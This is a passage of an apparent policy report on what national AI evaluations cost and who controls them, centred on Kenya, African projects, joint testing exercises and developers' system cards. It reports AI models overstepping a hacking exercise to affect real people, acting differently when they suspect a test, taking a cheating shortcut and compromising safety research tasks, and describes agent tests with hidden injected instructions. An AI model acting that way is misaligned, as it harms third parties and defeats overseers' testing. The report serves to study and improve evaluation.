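Such work can require only modest hardware if the model is small. In one African project that Adan and colleagues examined, the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI needed about 20 hours of computing on a high-end graphics processor for a study of speech recognition. In another, a team at two South African universities used university computers and rented cloud machines to study the emotional tone of text. The team had no outside funding and depended on volunteers to label the data. The largest open-weight models need far more equipment than either project used, so a small institute may have to examine the internals of a smaller model from the same family and test the full-sized one through a hosting company.

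### What only the developer can give

Developers control access to closed models before release. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them on 9 November, the day the model was released. It had API access and some information from Anthropic, including answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR worked without payment and wrote the first draft of the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR disclosed these terms, so readers can take them into account. A government that accepted the same terms would have to decide whether they left it free to publish an unwelcome finding.

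Developers also control access to versions with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks some requests about biology and cybersecurity. Only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos. An evaluator with access only to Fable therefore learns little about what an attacker could do after getting round its safeguards.

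So far, few governments have this kind of access. None of the 12 African projects in Adan and colleagues' study documented access to a model before release or to the internals of a closed one, so their findings came too late to affect release decisions. Even the United States has relied on voluntary testing arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*.

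### What 12,000 answers cost

Suppose Kenya's health ministry wants to compare two chatbots for use in clinics. Its team writes 500 questions that a nurse might ask and prepares them in English, Kiswahili, Kikuyu and Dholuo. It puts every question to each model three times in each language, which makes 500 × 4 × 3 × 2, or 12,000 runs. If a question and its answer together average 2,000 tokens, the test uses 24 million tokens.

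Providers charge by the million tokens, and their prices vary widely. The table uses $10 and $50 per million to show the range a team might plan for. The writing and translation times are also illustrative, and would be longer for difficult medical cases.

| Task | Amount of work | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Write the scenarios and agree on correct answers | 500 at 30 minutes each | 250 hours |
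| Translate them into three more languages | 1,500 at 15 minutes each | 375 hours |
| Run both models | 24 million tokens | $240 at the lower price, $1,200 at the higher |
| Check a tenth of the answers by hand | 1,200 at five minutes each | 100 hours |

Staff time is the main expense. At $20 an hour, the 725 hours of work cost $14,500, about 12 times the token bill at the higher price. The hand-checking alone would cost $2,000. Using a second model to score the answers might double the token bill. Testing a model that reasons at length before answering could multiply it by ten, to $12,000 at the higher price, which is still less than the cost of staff.

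Testing agents can cost much more. If each run used 200,000 tokens, 12,000 runs would cost $24,000 at the lower price and $120,000 at the higher. A small institute would have to use fewer tasks or repeat them less often.

The team can also reuse most of the work from the clinic test. When one of the developers releases a new version, the team can run the same questions again for $120 to $600 and check a tenth of the answers in 50 hours. That makes repeated testing affordable, even with a new model every few months, as long as the ministry keeps the questions private.

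### How much the result can prove

Suppose one model gives a dangerous answer to 25 of the 500 Kiswahili questions, a failure rate of 5%. The usual formula for the margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where *p* is the failure rate and *n* is the number of questions. Here it gives 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95/500), or about 2 percentage points. The true rate is therefore probably between 3% and 7%, provided the questions are a fair sample of what nurses ask. Halving the margin would take four times as many questions.

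Asking each of the 500 questions three times gives less information than asking 1,500 different questions, because a model that gets a dose wrong once is likely to get it wrong again. The repeats mainly show how consistent the model's answers are, so adding questions usually improves the estimate more than adding repeats.

If the second model fails on 7% of the questions, the ministry cannot yet conclude that it is worse, because the margin of error on the difference is about 3 points when the team treats the results as two separate samples. Since both models answered the same questions, the team can get a more precise comparison by counting the questions that only one of them failed. A test of this size can find common faults but is poor at ruling out rare ones. If a model never fails in 500 questions, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or 6,000 dangerous answers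 in a million conversations.

NAAIMES advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample. Adan and colleagues report that automated judging in the network's 2025 exercise on agents was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan team should therefore spend more of its 100 hours on Kiswahili, Kikuyu and Dholuo than on English.

It could also choose more carefully which answers staff read. At a 5% failure rate, a random tenth of the 12,000 answers would contain only about 60 failures, or seven or eight for each combination of model and language. The automated scorer would flag about 600 of the full 12,000 as dangerous. Staff could read all of those in 50 hours and spend the other 50 on a random sample of answers that passed. They would catch most of the false alarms and could roughly estimate how many dangerous answers the scorer had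 missed.

### Free tools

The team can use existing testing software instead of writing its own. Inspect, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a free toolkit in which an evaluator combines a set of questions, a procedure for putting them to a model and a method of scoring the answers. The evaluator can then run the same test on another model by changing a setting. Singapore's Moonshot, which is unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a similar toolkit. Both include many public benchmarks. In June 2026, UK AISI also released its Engineering Playbook, which gives everyone access to parts of the software behind its own evaluations.

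A programmer can learn to run an existing benchmark with these tools fairly quickly, but choosing which benchmark to run is harder. NAAIMES warns against saturated tests, on which all the leading models score highly, and points out that automation favours whatever a machine can score easily. A multiple-choice medical exam is simple to mark, but a nurse needs advice in full sentences, and a chatbot that passes the exam could still give confusing instructions about a dose.

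### What national tests have found

Taiwan provides one of the clearest examples of a government testing imported AI for itself. In November 2025 its main intelligence agency, the National Security Bureau, reported on five Chinese chatbot apps: DeepSeek, Doubao, Yiyan, Tongyi and Yuanbao. The bureau first reviewed cybersecurity reports and intelligence from abroad, according to the Taipei Times (2025). It then worked with two law-enforcement agencies to check the apps against 15 security indicators and their answers against 10 content indicators.

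Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan warns of biases, data breach in Deepseek, other Chinese AI* (2025) reports that Tongyi failed 11 of the 15 security indicators, Doubao and Yuanbao 10 each, Yiyan nine and DeepSeek eight. All five asked for the user's location, collected screenshots and technical details of the phone, and made users accept privacy terms that the bureau considered unreasonable. In their answers, all five called Taiwan part of China, and the bureau said they avoided words such as "democracy" and "human rights".

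The security results are the more useful part for other countries. A developer's report on a model usually covers its abilities and safeguards, so a ministry could not learn from it what data the phone app collects. Inspectors can find this out without the model's weights by examining the permissions the app requests and the data it sends. The answers about Taiwan's status probably surprised few Taiwanese officials, but the test gave schools and government offices a concrete record of them. Days later, a deputy minister told legislators that government agencies could not use Chinese AI apps (Taipei Times, 2025).

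The inspection's main weakness is that it covered only Chinese products. Many apps from other countries also ask for a user's location, so eight failures out of 15 are hard to interpret without results for an American or European chatbot on the same list. An intelligence agency that has long warned of Chinese influence also had an obvious interest in the outcome. Publishing the questions and the full scoring rules would have let others check whether that interest affected the results.

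The US government did compare DeepSeek with American models. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, found that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common method of attack, compared with 8% for American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. American officials had reasons to favour American products, but DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a sceptical government could download the model and try the same kind of attack.

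Kenyan evaluators have also found problems that an English test would miss. While annotating Kiswahili answers in a joint testing exercise, they saw models add a disclaimer and then give part of the harmful instructions. A scorer that looked for words of refusal could have counted those answers as safe.

### Staff, specialists and secrets

Funding would remove much of what holds back local testing. It would pay for translators, clinicians, programmers and tokens, and for training nurses and lawyers in test design. It can also keep a team together between model releases.

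Specialist tests of a model's hacking and biological weapons capabilities are harder to buy. Britain's institute describes itself as the world's largest government team in AI safety and security research and works closely with the country's cybersecurity and defence science agencies, but it still lost control of a test in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

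UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of tests and a review of how the institute designs them. Several teams worked on these changes, with help from the national cybersecurity agency, before most testing could resume around the start of October. A small institute that bought the same model access but lacked these precautions could harm the people it was supposed to protect.

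A wealthy country could build its own testing team over several years if it could attract the specialists. Biological tests also require knowledge that governments keep secret, and a large budget doesn't guarantee access to it. Most other countries would do better to spend the money on one or two people who can read the larger institutes' reports critically.

A ministry can buy as much access to a closed model as it wants from the day of release, but it can test the model before then only if the developer agrees.

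### Models that suspect a test

An evaluator needs the model to behave in a test as it would with real users. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warned that models were more often telling tests apart from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Stronger evidence has since come from a pre-release test by Britain's institute, UK AISI, in which Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. UK AISI published its findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported the figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

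A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently as a result. Anthropic tried to measure this effect by examining its models' internals during its own automated audits. In 43% of the records for Mythos 5.2, reviewers linked a belief that it was being tested to a particular choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic offers almost no estimate of how much these choices changed the results, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because a regulator needs to know whether a 5% failure rate in testing means 6% or 30% in use.

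A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days, tried only one added line because such measurements are expensive, and called the findings very tentative. The result still shows how a model could pass a government's test and behave worse afterwards.

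More money would pay for more runs, but if a model behaves better when a prompt looks like a test, 12,000 answers are no more informative than 500 about how it behaves in ordinary use. Anthropic and other well-funded organisations have not solved this problem, and an evaluator with only API access cannot examine the model's internals for signs that it is treating the prompts as a test.

A model's ability to detect tests is probably less of a problem for ordinary local questions. A nurse's question about a dose looks the same in a test as in a clinic, and detecting a test cannot supply an answer the model lacks. Tests of refusals and agents' conduct are more vulnerable, because a model could behave well only when it detects a test. A national team can check for this by running a few dozen of its own tasks with and without a line that announces a test, and reporting both failure rates. It can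 also base its scenarios on real messages, with spelling mistakes and missing details left in. Once the chatbot is in use, clinicians can review a sample of actual conversations, with patients' names removed, and compare the failure rate with the one from the test.

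## Who pays for the tests and runs them when countries evaluate AI together?

When AI safety institutes test models together, the lead institutes run the models and appear to pay for it. Other members translate prompts, write tasks and check answers, and some also run their own tests. Outside these exercises, African evaluators have mostly relied on short grants or free credits, sometimes from the company whose model they were testing. Kenya has moved from checking answers to designing tasks, but there is no record of its institute running a model.

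### A network with ten members

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes opened its first meeting in San Francisco on 20 November 2024, with the United States as chair. In December 2025, Britain became its coordinator and the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

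Governments and foundations promised more than $11 million at the launch of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*. The money was for research on synthetic content, such as faked voices and images, and did not pay for joint tests. South Korea promised $1.8 million a year for four years through its own institute's programme, and Australia's national science agency was investing about $1.4 million a year. But the only government money meant for developing countries came from USAID, which set aside $3.8 million for a single fiscal year and closed in 2025. A fund backed by frontier labs and philanthropies added $1 million.

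### What the exercises tested

The network has published three joint testing exercises. Two of them had a separate part on cybersecurity.

| Exercise | Models | Languages | Tasks | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 in one test | School maths, reading comprehension, general knowledge | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
| Languages, February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | 10 | Up to 699 prompts per language on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards | Singapore; Japan and Australia repeated one language each |
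| Cybersecurity, February 2025 | Mistral Large | English, Korean, Japanese | 40 hacking tasks and a French set of 13,000 prompts | United Kingdom |
| Agents, July 2025 | Two unnamed models, one closed and one open-weight | 9 | 156 tasks per language on fraud and leaks of private information | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations |
| Agents and cybersecurity, July 2025 | Two unnamed open-weight models | Not varied | 119 hacking and coding tasks | United Kingdom, European Union, Australia |

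The pilot is a good argument for testing together. Three institutes gave the same model the same school maths problems, and it scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in the United States'. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the teams compared their code and records and traced the gap to how their software picked out the model's final answer and how long an answer it allowed. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. Without the comparison, Singapore might have kept a figure six points too low. The three institutes could find the cause because each had run the test and kept its own records.

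Their reading comprehension scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7. The American team, which had put the most work into its instructions to the model, scored highest. The United States alone ran the test in 14 languages. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Kiswahili.

### Ten languages and two anonymous models

Japan and Singapore led the language tests in the second exercise. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts, Singapore ran them on two models, and a third model scored the answers. Native speakers then checked the scores. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Every language scored within about 10 to 15 points of English. The models were weakest against attempts to trick them into ignoring their rules, where at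 least one gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, English scored below the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

The two models differed by up to 31 points in Kiswahili, which would matter a great deal to a Kenyan ministry choosing between them. But the published results call them only Model A and Model B, so the ministry could not tell which was safer. The names were withheld because the exercise was meant to improve testing methods, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warned readers not to treat the results as a judgement on whether any system was unsafe or fit for release. The exercise could still improve Kenya's next test.

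Some prompts did not suit the places they were supposed to represent. Part of the material came from a Japanese dataset, so reviewers of the Telugu answers had to judge what a model said about a Yokohama man's family. Canadian reviewers found that a prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, meant to test respect for copyright, did not work in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016.

### Agents, fraud and ten Kenyan tasks

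In the third exercise, each model acted as an agent with simulated tools, such as a file reader or a payment service. Some tasks were direct requests to commit fraud. In others, the request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal money or data. Kenya's ten fraud tasks and their tools were new. Most of the other tasks came from existing public tests.

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that reviewers passed an average of about 46% of one model's runs and 23% of the other's. These figures make the agents look more dangerous than they were. Agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks in English, often because they could not use the tools properly, and for some tasks the scoring rules counted this as a failure. Each result also came from a single run, and two percentage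 points amounted to about three tasks.

Two other models, used as automated judges, disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. Disagreement was usually highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In one case the judges classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In most languages they were also more lenient than the human reviewers, so an institute that relied on them alone would probably have underestimated the risk.

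The cybersecurity part of the exercise examined which details of a test change its result. The choice of task set mattered most. Giving the agent extra instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference, and raising the token limit beyond a million hardly helped. A small team can use these findings to save money on its own tests.

### Who did which job

Adan and colleagues used the published records of all three exercises to code each member's role. This gave 29 entries, because the United States did not take part in the third exercise. The table counts what each institute did, out of the exercises in which it had a recorded role.

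| Institute | Ran models | Led the exercise or a part of it | Led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Australia | 2 of 2 | None | 2 of 2 |
| France | 1 of 2 | None | 2 of 2 |
| Japan | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| United States | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| South Korea | 1 of 2 | None | 1 of 2 |
| European Union | 1 of 2 | None | None |
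| Kenya | None | None | 1 of 2 |
| Canada | None | None | None |

The lead institutes ran models in every exercise and built the tools for analysing the results. In the second exercise, Kenya checked Kiswahili answers and wrote the Kiswahili analysis. In the third, it was one of four non-lead institutes that contributed substantially to the design, and the only one of the four with no record of running a model. Singapore ran the Kenyan tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own instruments.

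Canada's position was similar. Its staff translated and checked material in Cantonese and Farsi and helped analyse the hacking tests, but there is no record that they ran a model in any exercise. Canada could surely have afforded to, so national income does not fully explain the division of work. Members may have agreed to specialise. The published reports do not show whether Canada or Kenya chose its role, and they may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's.

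Adan and colleagues also note that the automated judges in the third exercise worked worst in the languages of those with the least control over them. Two of the three languages with the most disagreement are Indian, and India is not a member of the network. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove a causal link. The second exercise is evidence against one, because its automated judge disagreed with people most often in Japanese, at 18.9%, even though Japan was one of the leaders. Kiswahili was not among the six languages where disagreement exceeded 5%. The exercises used different judges and tasks, so their results are not directly comparable. Still, a lack of training data and poor translation seem likelier causes than the division of authority. Kenya's limited role was still a problem, because the people best able to notice bad Kiswahili scores had little say in how the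 judge worked.

### What would it have cost Kenya to run its own tasks?

The network's summaries of the first two exercises give no costs. The institutes that ran the models presumably paid for the computing, while each member paid its own translators and reviewers. If so, Kenya and Canada contributed mainly staff time, which was also the largest expense in the clinic chatbot example.

Running the ten Kenyan tasks would have been cheap. Testing two models in nine languages takes 180 runs. At 200,000 tokens per run, a generous allowance for an agent, that comes to 36 million tokens, which would cost between $360 and $1,800 at the prices in the clinic example. The hacking tests were more expensive because each model had ten attempts at each of 119 tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. If every attempt had used its full allowance, testing one model once would have cost nearly $30,000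 at the lower price, and the institutes repeated the tests under several settings.

Kenya would not have needed a developer's permission for most of this work either. All the models tested in the first two exercises had open weights, as did three of the four in the third. A country could repeat the language tests by downloading the models or renting them from a hosting company. The main obstacles were therefore probably engineers' time and how the network divided the work, although hosting the largest models would also have required powerful computers.

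### Power, access, adequacy and independence

Adan and colleagues devised a four-part framework to describe such arrangements. Power covers who decides what to test and how to score it (design authority), and who controls the computers, data, funding and model access that the test needs (infrastructure authority). Access covers the terms on which an evaluator can use these resources, including how long the access lasts and whether someone can withdraw it. Adequacy combines a test's rigour with its fit to the setting. Independence requires free judgement, repeatable tests and continuity.

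An institute can contribute tasks or data to a joint test under rules that others set, as Kenya did, or it can set the rules itself, including what counts as harm. Kenya contributed a local fraud problem to an international test, but under the common rules, an agent that began a fraud and then stopped to ask a question still failed. Kenya may well have agreed with that rule, but it did not have the final say on it.

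The researchers then applied the framework to African projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 possible sources, examined 47 closely and kept 12 projects. Three people coded each project separately and settled disagreements by discussion. The projects fell into three groups, depending on who held each kind of authority.

| Group | Who controlled the work | Projects |
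|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Outsiders controlled the resources and all or part of the design | Kenya's work in two joint exercises, a medical test by Georgia Tech and Google, an ultrasound study from Barcelona |
| Dependent innovation | Africans led the design but controlled no testing resources | The Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench language tests, and two reviews that ran no models |
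| Constrained independence | Africans led the design and controlled all or some of the resources | Sunbird AI, SAfriSenti, Lelapa AI |

In a fourth arrangement, seen only in the joint exercises, an institute runs tests that others designed. The example is the EU's AI Office, which was one of three members that ran the hacking tests for agents, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025), but has no recorded role in designing them.

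The Barcelona study shows that a lack of computers is not always the problem. Hospitals in Egypt, Uganda, Ghana, Malawi and Algeria supplied ultrasound scans from 120 patients, and researchers in Spain used them to test a model on a single consumer graphics card, which a university in any of the five countries could probably have bought. Ten co-authors from African institutions received credit for collecting images, but the African partners had no documented role in the analysis.

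### Free credits from the companies under test

The Uhura project has the clearest conflict of interest. Masakhane, an African research community, designed it to test models' scientific knowledge and truthfulness in six African languages. The team tested Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. OpenAI supplied free credits and employed several co-authors. IrokoBench had support from five short-term sources, including Oracle, OpenAI and Google, and AfroBench used credits from Google and OpenAI. Lelapa AI trained and tested its own model on eight high-end processors, using free credits from Microsoft.

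Adan and colleagues do not report a company suppressing a result, and all these teams published their work. Free credits also allowed tests that nobody else was paying for. But a team has to apply again when its credits run out, and the company can refuse without giving a reason. Researchers who expect to reapply may soften a criticism or choose a safer subject, even if nobody asks them to. Outsiders cannot easily check for this, since none of the commercial programmes discloses its rules on what researchers may publish.

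Sunbird AI in Uganda and the South African team behind SAfriSenti avoided this dependence. Sunbird paid for its processors with a grant from the Hewlett Foundation, an American charity. SAfriSenti, a study of emotional tone in text, covered more than 115,000 Twitter posts in five languages and had no outside funding. These were the only two projects that Adan and colleagues rated high on independence.

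That rating depends partly on a coding rule that treats a charity's grant as a resource the evaluator controls, because the funder cannot take it back during the project. The rule makes sense for a single study, but it hides the problem biosafety offices had. Sunbird controlled its processors only while its grant lasted, and then it needed another. SAfriSenti's university computers are likely to last longer, although its reliance on volunteers limits how much it can do.

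The coding of projects that used credits is also debatable. Under the published rule, credits from a provider count as partial control. Lelapa received that rating, but Uhura and AfroBench, which also used credits, and IrokoBench, which combined credits with grants, were rated as having no control. If these three had the same rating as Lelapa, they would move to the most independent group, leaving only the two reviews that ran no models in the middle group.

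The main finding, that control over design alone never gave a project more than partial independence, is more robust. But Adan and colleagues define independence to include the ability to run and repeat tests, so evaluators without their own resources will score lower almost by definition. They acknowledge this and describe the result as a pattern in a small number of cases. They also studied only projects that left enough public documents. The evidence shows that these dependencies exist, but not how common they are across Africa.

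### A minimum standard for outside evaluators

Adan and colleagues also compared the projects with AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's 2025 standard for outside evaluations of companies' systems. Under AEF-1, evaluators must be able to ask the model any question, and ideally to inspect its internals. They also need enough time, enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and the freedom to decide the scope and methods of the evaluation and how to present the results. They must explain their methods openly.

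None of the eight evaluations with an African evaluator documented all of these conditions, though few academic evaluations anywhere would, and several of the projects did not test a company's product. Kenya fell short because it had no independent access to the models in the joint exercises. Sunbird and SAfriSenti came closest to the standard, and fell short because of limited resources rather than a provider's terms.

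A team can also meet AEF-1 once and then have no money to evaluate the next model. The standard applies to one evaluation at a time, so a government that uses it to choose an evaluator should ask separately how the team will pay for its work the following year.

### Who works at Kenya's institute?

Little is public about the budget or size of Kenya's institute. Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* reported that Kenya joined the network through its Special Envoy for Technology, Philip Thigo. Nine months later, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute. Adan and Wiaterek, who co-wrote that paper, also wrote the 2026 study, which describes Kenya's institute as having a permanent team and a mandate of several years. The institute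 may have become better established in between, or the researchers may have changed what they counted as one.

The same four Kenyans contributed to the second and third exercises, a small sign of continuity. Singapore had 12 contributors each time, and Australia went from seven to about 14. One of the Kenyans, Stephanie Kasaon, listed an affiliation with AI Action Lab in the 2025 paper, so the institute may draw on people from outside government. Australia does so openly, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names researchers from Data61, part of the national science agency, among those it relied on. Borrowing specialists is a sensible way to staff a small institute if they can return for the next test.

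Kenya may soon have more use for the institute's work. In June 2026, its cabinet set up a standing committee to steer AI policy across government, according to CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. If the committee asks for evidence before ministries buy AI systems, it could use the evaluators' results.

Foreign partners supply much of the money and computing for AI work in Nairobi generally. The African Centre for Technology Studies (ACTS), a research organisation there, has an AI institute separate from the government's. ACTS's *Africa Marks a Historic Step towards Ethical AI Development* acknowledges support from a programme funded by Canadian, British and Swedish aid bodies. At a 2026 forum in Nairobi, Italy's ambassador described the distribution of 1.5 million hours of processor time with the Italian computing centre Cineca, along with credits from Amazon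 and Microsoft, according to UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact*. That is 75,000 times the processor time Sunbird needed for its speech study. Even a tiny share would greatly increase what a small evaluation team could do, if the terms let the team choose what to test.

Skilled evaluators may be harder to find than processors. At a discussion in February 2026, Thigo said that most African governments lacked the technical talent to put AI policy into practice and that scientists needed access to models to evaluate them. Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026) also records the announcement of an African Compute Initiative at the University of Cape Town, which will share processors with researchers at other African universities. African evaluators who use it would depend less on foreign companies, but the university will have to keep paying for electricity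 and replacement hardware.

### How closely does this match biosafety?

AI evaluation most closely resembles biosafety in how it is funded. Adan and colleagues found that all 12 African projects ran on time-limited resources, and none of the five that measured models' abilities had documented computing resources beyond the current project. Biosafety offices faced the same funding gap between GEF grants. Kenya's institute also resembles many of the Protocol's members, which had permanent staff but no reliable budget for their work.

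Countries also received standard methods in both cases. Singapore wrote a guide for reviewers, so the other participants didn't have to write their own, and UNEP's Toolkit similarly helped national coordinators. But the network's members had more freedom to change what they received. Australia and France proposed extra measures, and France rewrote the instructions to the automated judge. Kenya added its own tasks after taking part in only one earlier exercise, whereas UNEP's workshops on risk assessment gave participants no practice on a case. The joint exercises are better training than most biosafety officials received, and they would be better still if each member ran part of the test itself, as Adan and colleagues propose.

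The AI arrangements are worse in one respect. The GEF did not sell modified seed, so a biosafety office that depended on its grants could criticise a seed company without upsetting its donor. But when OpenAI gives credits to a team that tests OpenAI's models, the donor is also the developer. An institute can avoid this conflict by paying for its own use of the model. For a test as small as Kenya's ten tasks, that would cost at most $1,800, the same as 90 hours of staff time at $20 an hour.

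## Do governments already lean on developers' reports and ready-made frameworks?

Governments use ready-made frameworks to judge how prepared they are for AI, and about 50 countries have worked with UNESCO's. It is harder to tell whether they rely on developers' reports to judge the models themselves, because no treaty requires a ministry to give reasons for adopting a model and outsiders rarely know what evidence its officials used. Those reports contain much of the public evidence about dangerous abilities, so a country that cannot test for such abilities has little else to read.

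### The system card as a dossier

A system card is the closest AI equivalent of the dossier that a seed company submits. The developer writes it, chooses most of the tests and publishes it when the model is released. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, is more than 200 pages long. It covers catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, harmful requests, the safety of agents, alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends), model welfare and general abilities.

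Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. Outside evaluators tested several versions of the model, some without safeguards, and Anthropic considered their findings when it decided to release the model.

| Evidence in the card | Who produced it | What a foreign reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on public benchmarks | Mostly Anthropic; figures for rival models generally come from their developers or public leaderboards | Some scores, by repeating the tests on Fable 5.1 through the API |
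| Automated virology tests | Anthropic, using tests that the biosecurity group SecureBio and others helped design | Whether the scores pass the stated thresholds |
| Help with chemical and biological weapons | Specialists from inside and outside the company | The rating scale and how far the specialists disagreed |
| Ability to do AI research | Anthropic and METR | Whether the two sets of findings agree |
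| Behaviour during use inside the company | Anthropic | Only whether the summary is consistent |

A careful reader can find weak points in a developer's report without using the model, as critics of Monsanto's drought-tolerant maize did with the company's data. For example, two chemistry specialists rated Mythos 5.1's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, but a third gave it zero on a scale of 0 to 4. With so few raters, an average would mean little.

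One virology test also ranked two models differently after Anthropic updated its software. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55, while Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic reasonably does not consider such differences meaningful, so the test cannot show which of the two models is more dangerous.

Anthropic's interpretation matters more in a test of political influence campaigns. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of risk. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people as targets. Both objections may be sound, but Anthropic set the threshold, ran the test and decided whether the score counted. A regulator would normally want to make that last decision itself.

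The card also describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having more permissive safeguards than Fable 5.1, and in another as having none. A biosafety official who found such an inconsistency could delay the decision until the applicant explained it. A foreign ministry can ask Anthropic for an explanation, but the company has no comparable reason to reply.

Outsiders cannot fill other gaps. Several of the biological results come from an earlier version of the model that had no safeguards and that the public cannot use. Anthropic describes the training data only in general terms, and it redacted parts of the wider risk report that the card relies on. The card also contains little about local performance. Anthropic acknowledges that output quality varies by language, but the multilingual section is about two pages long and reports only two multiple-choice benchmarks.

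Even a thorough review would soon be out of date. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), version 5.2 came out on 9 November, ten weeks after the card for 5.1.

### What a Norwegian review found

Norway has no frontier lab, but researchers there can still review the system cards that developers publish. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes how the research organisation's Centre for AI Security and Safety compared an earlier Anthropic card with four of its predecessors and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers aimed to judge the documents, not to test the models. Testing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have been impossible when Simula published the article, which reported that Anthropic had shut both down worldwide to comply with a US export-control directive barring foreigners from using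 them.

The researchers found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, which depended on internal software, large computing budgets or settings that the API did not offer. They also objected to how Anthropic had presented a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included the finding in the card, but under a headline the researchers considered reassuring. The multiple is hard to interpret without the starting rate, since a sevenfold rise from 0.1% is less alarming than one from 5%. Still, the researchers had found an important result that a busy official might have missed.

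They also reported a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without notifying users. If someone repeats a test through the API, a low score could therefore reflect the safeguard rather than the model's ability. The reviewers found similar shortcomings at OpenAI and Google, and judged that Anthropic disclosed more than either about comparisons with competitors and about test questions that had leaked into training data.

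According to Simula's *CAISS reports*, the centre has also audited Borealis, a family of Norwegian language models. This is a sensible division of work for a small team, but it means the centre gave the imported model a document review rather than an audit.

Outsiders who test a model can reach different conclusions from the same answers, depending on how they treat refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard academic test, but still got the highest score recorded at the time, 53%. In some outside tests, an older Claude model answered whatever Fable 5 refused, and the pair ranked at or near the top. Fable 5 ranked much lower in tests that counted refusals as failures. A hospital that wants to know how often it will get an answer needs results that count refusals as failures, though someone studying what the model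 knows may prefer the other kind.

External evidence in a system card also has limits. The card for Mythos 5.2 included a short review by METR, but by the time the card came out, METR had completed a broader assessment of AI research at Anthropic. That assessment drew on much more internal information, and METR was referring readers to it instead.

### How much do developers publish?

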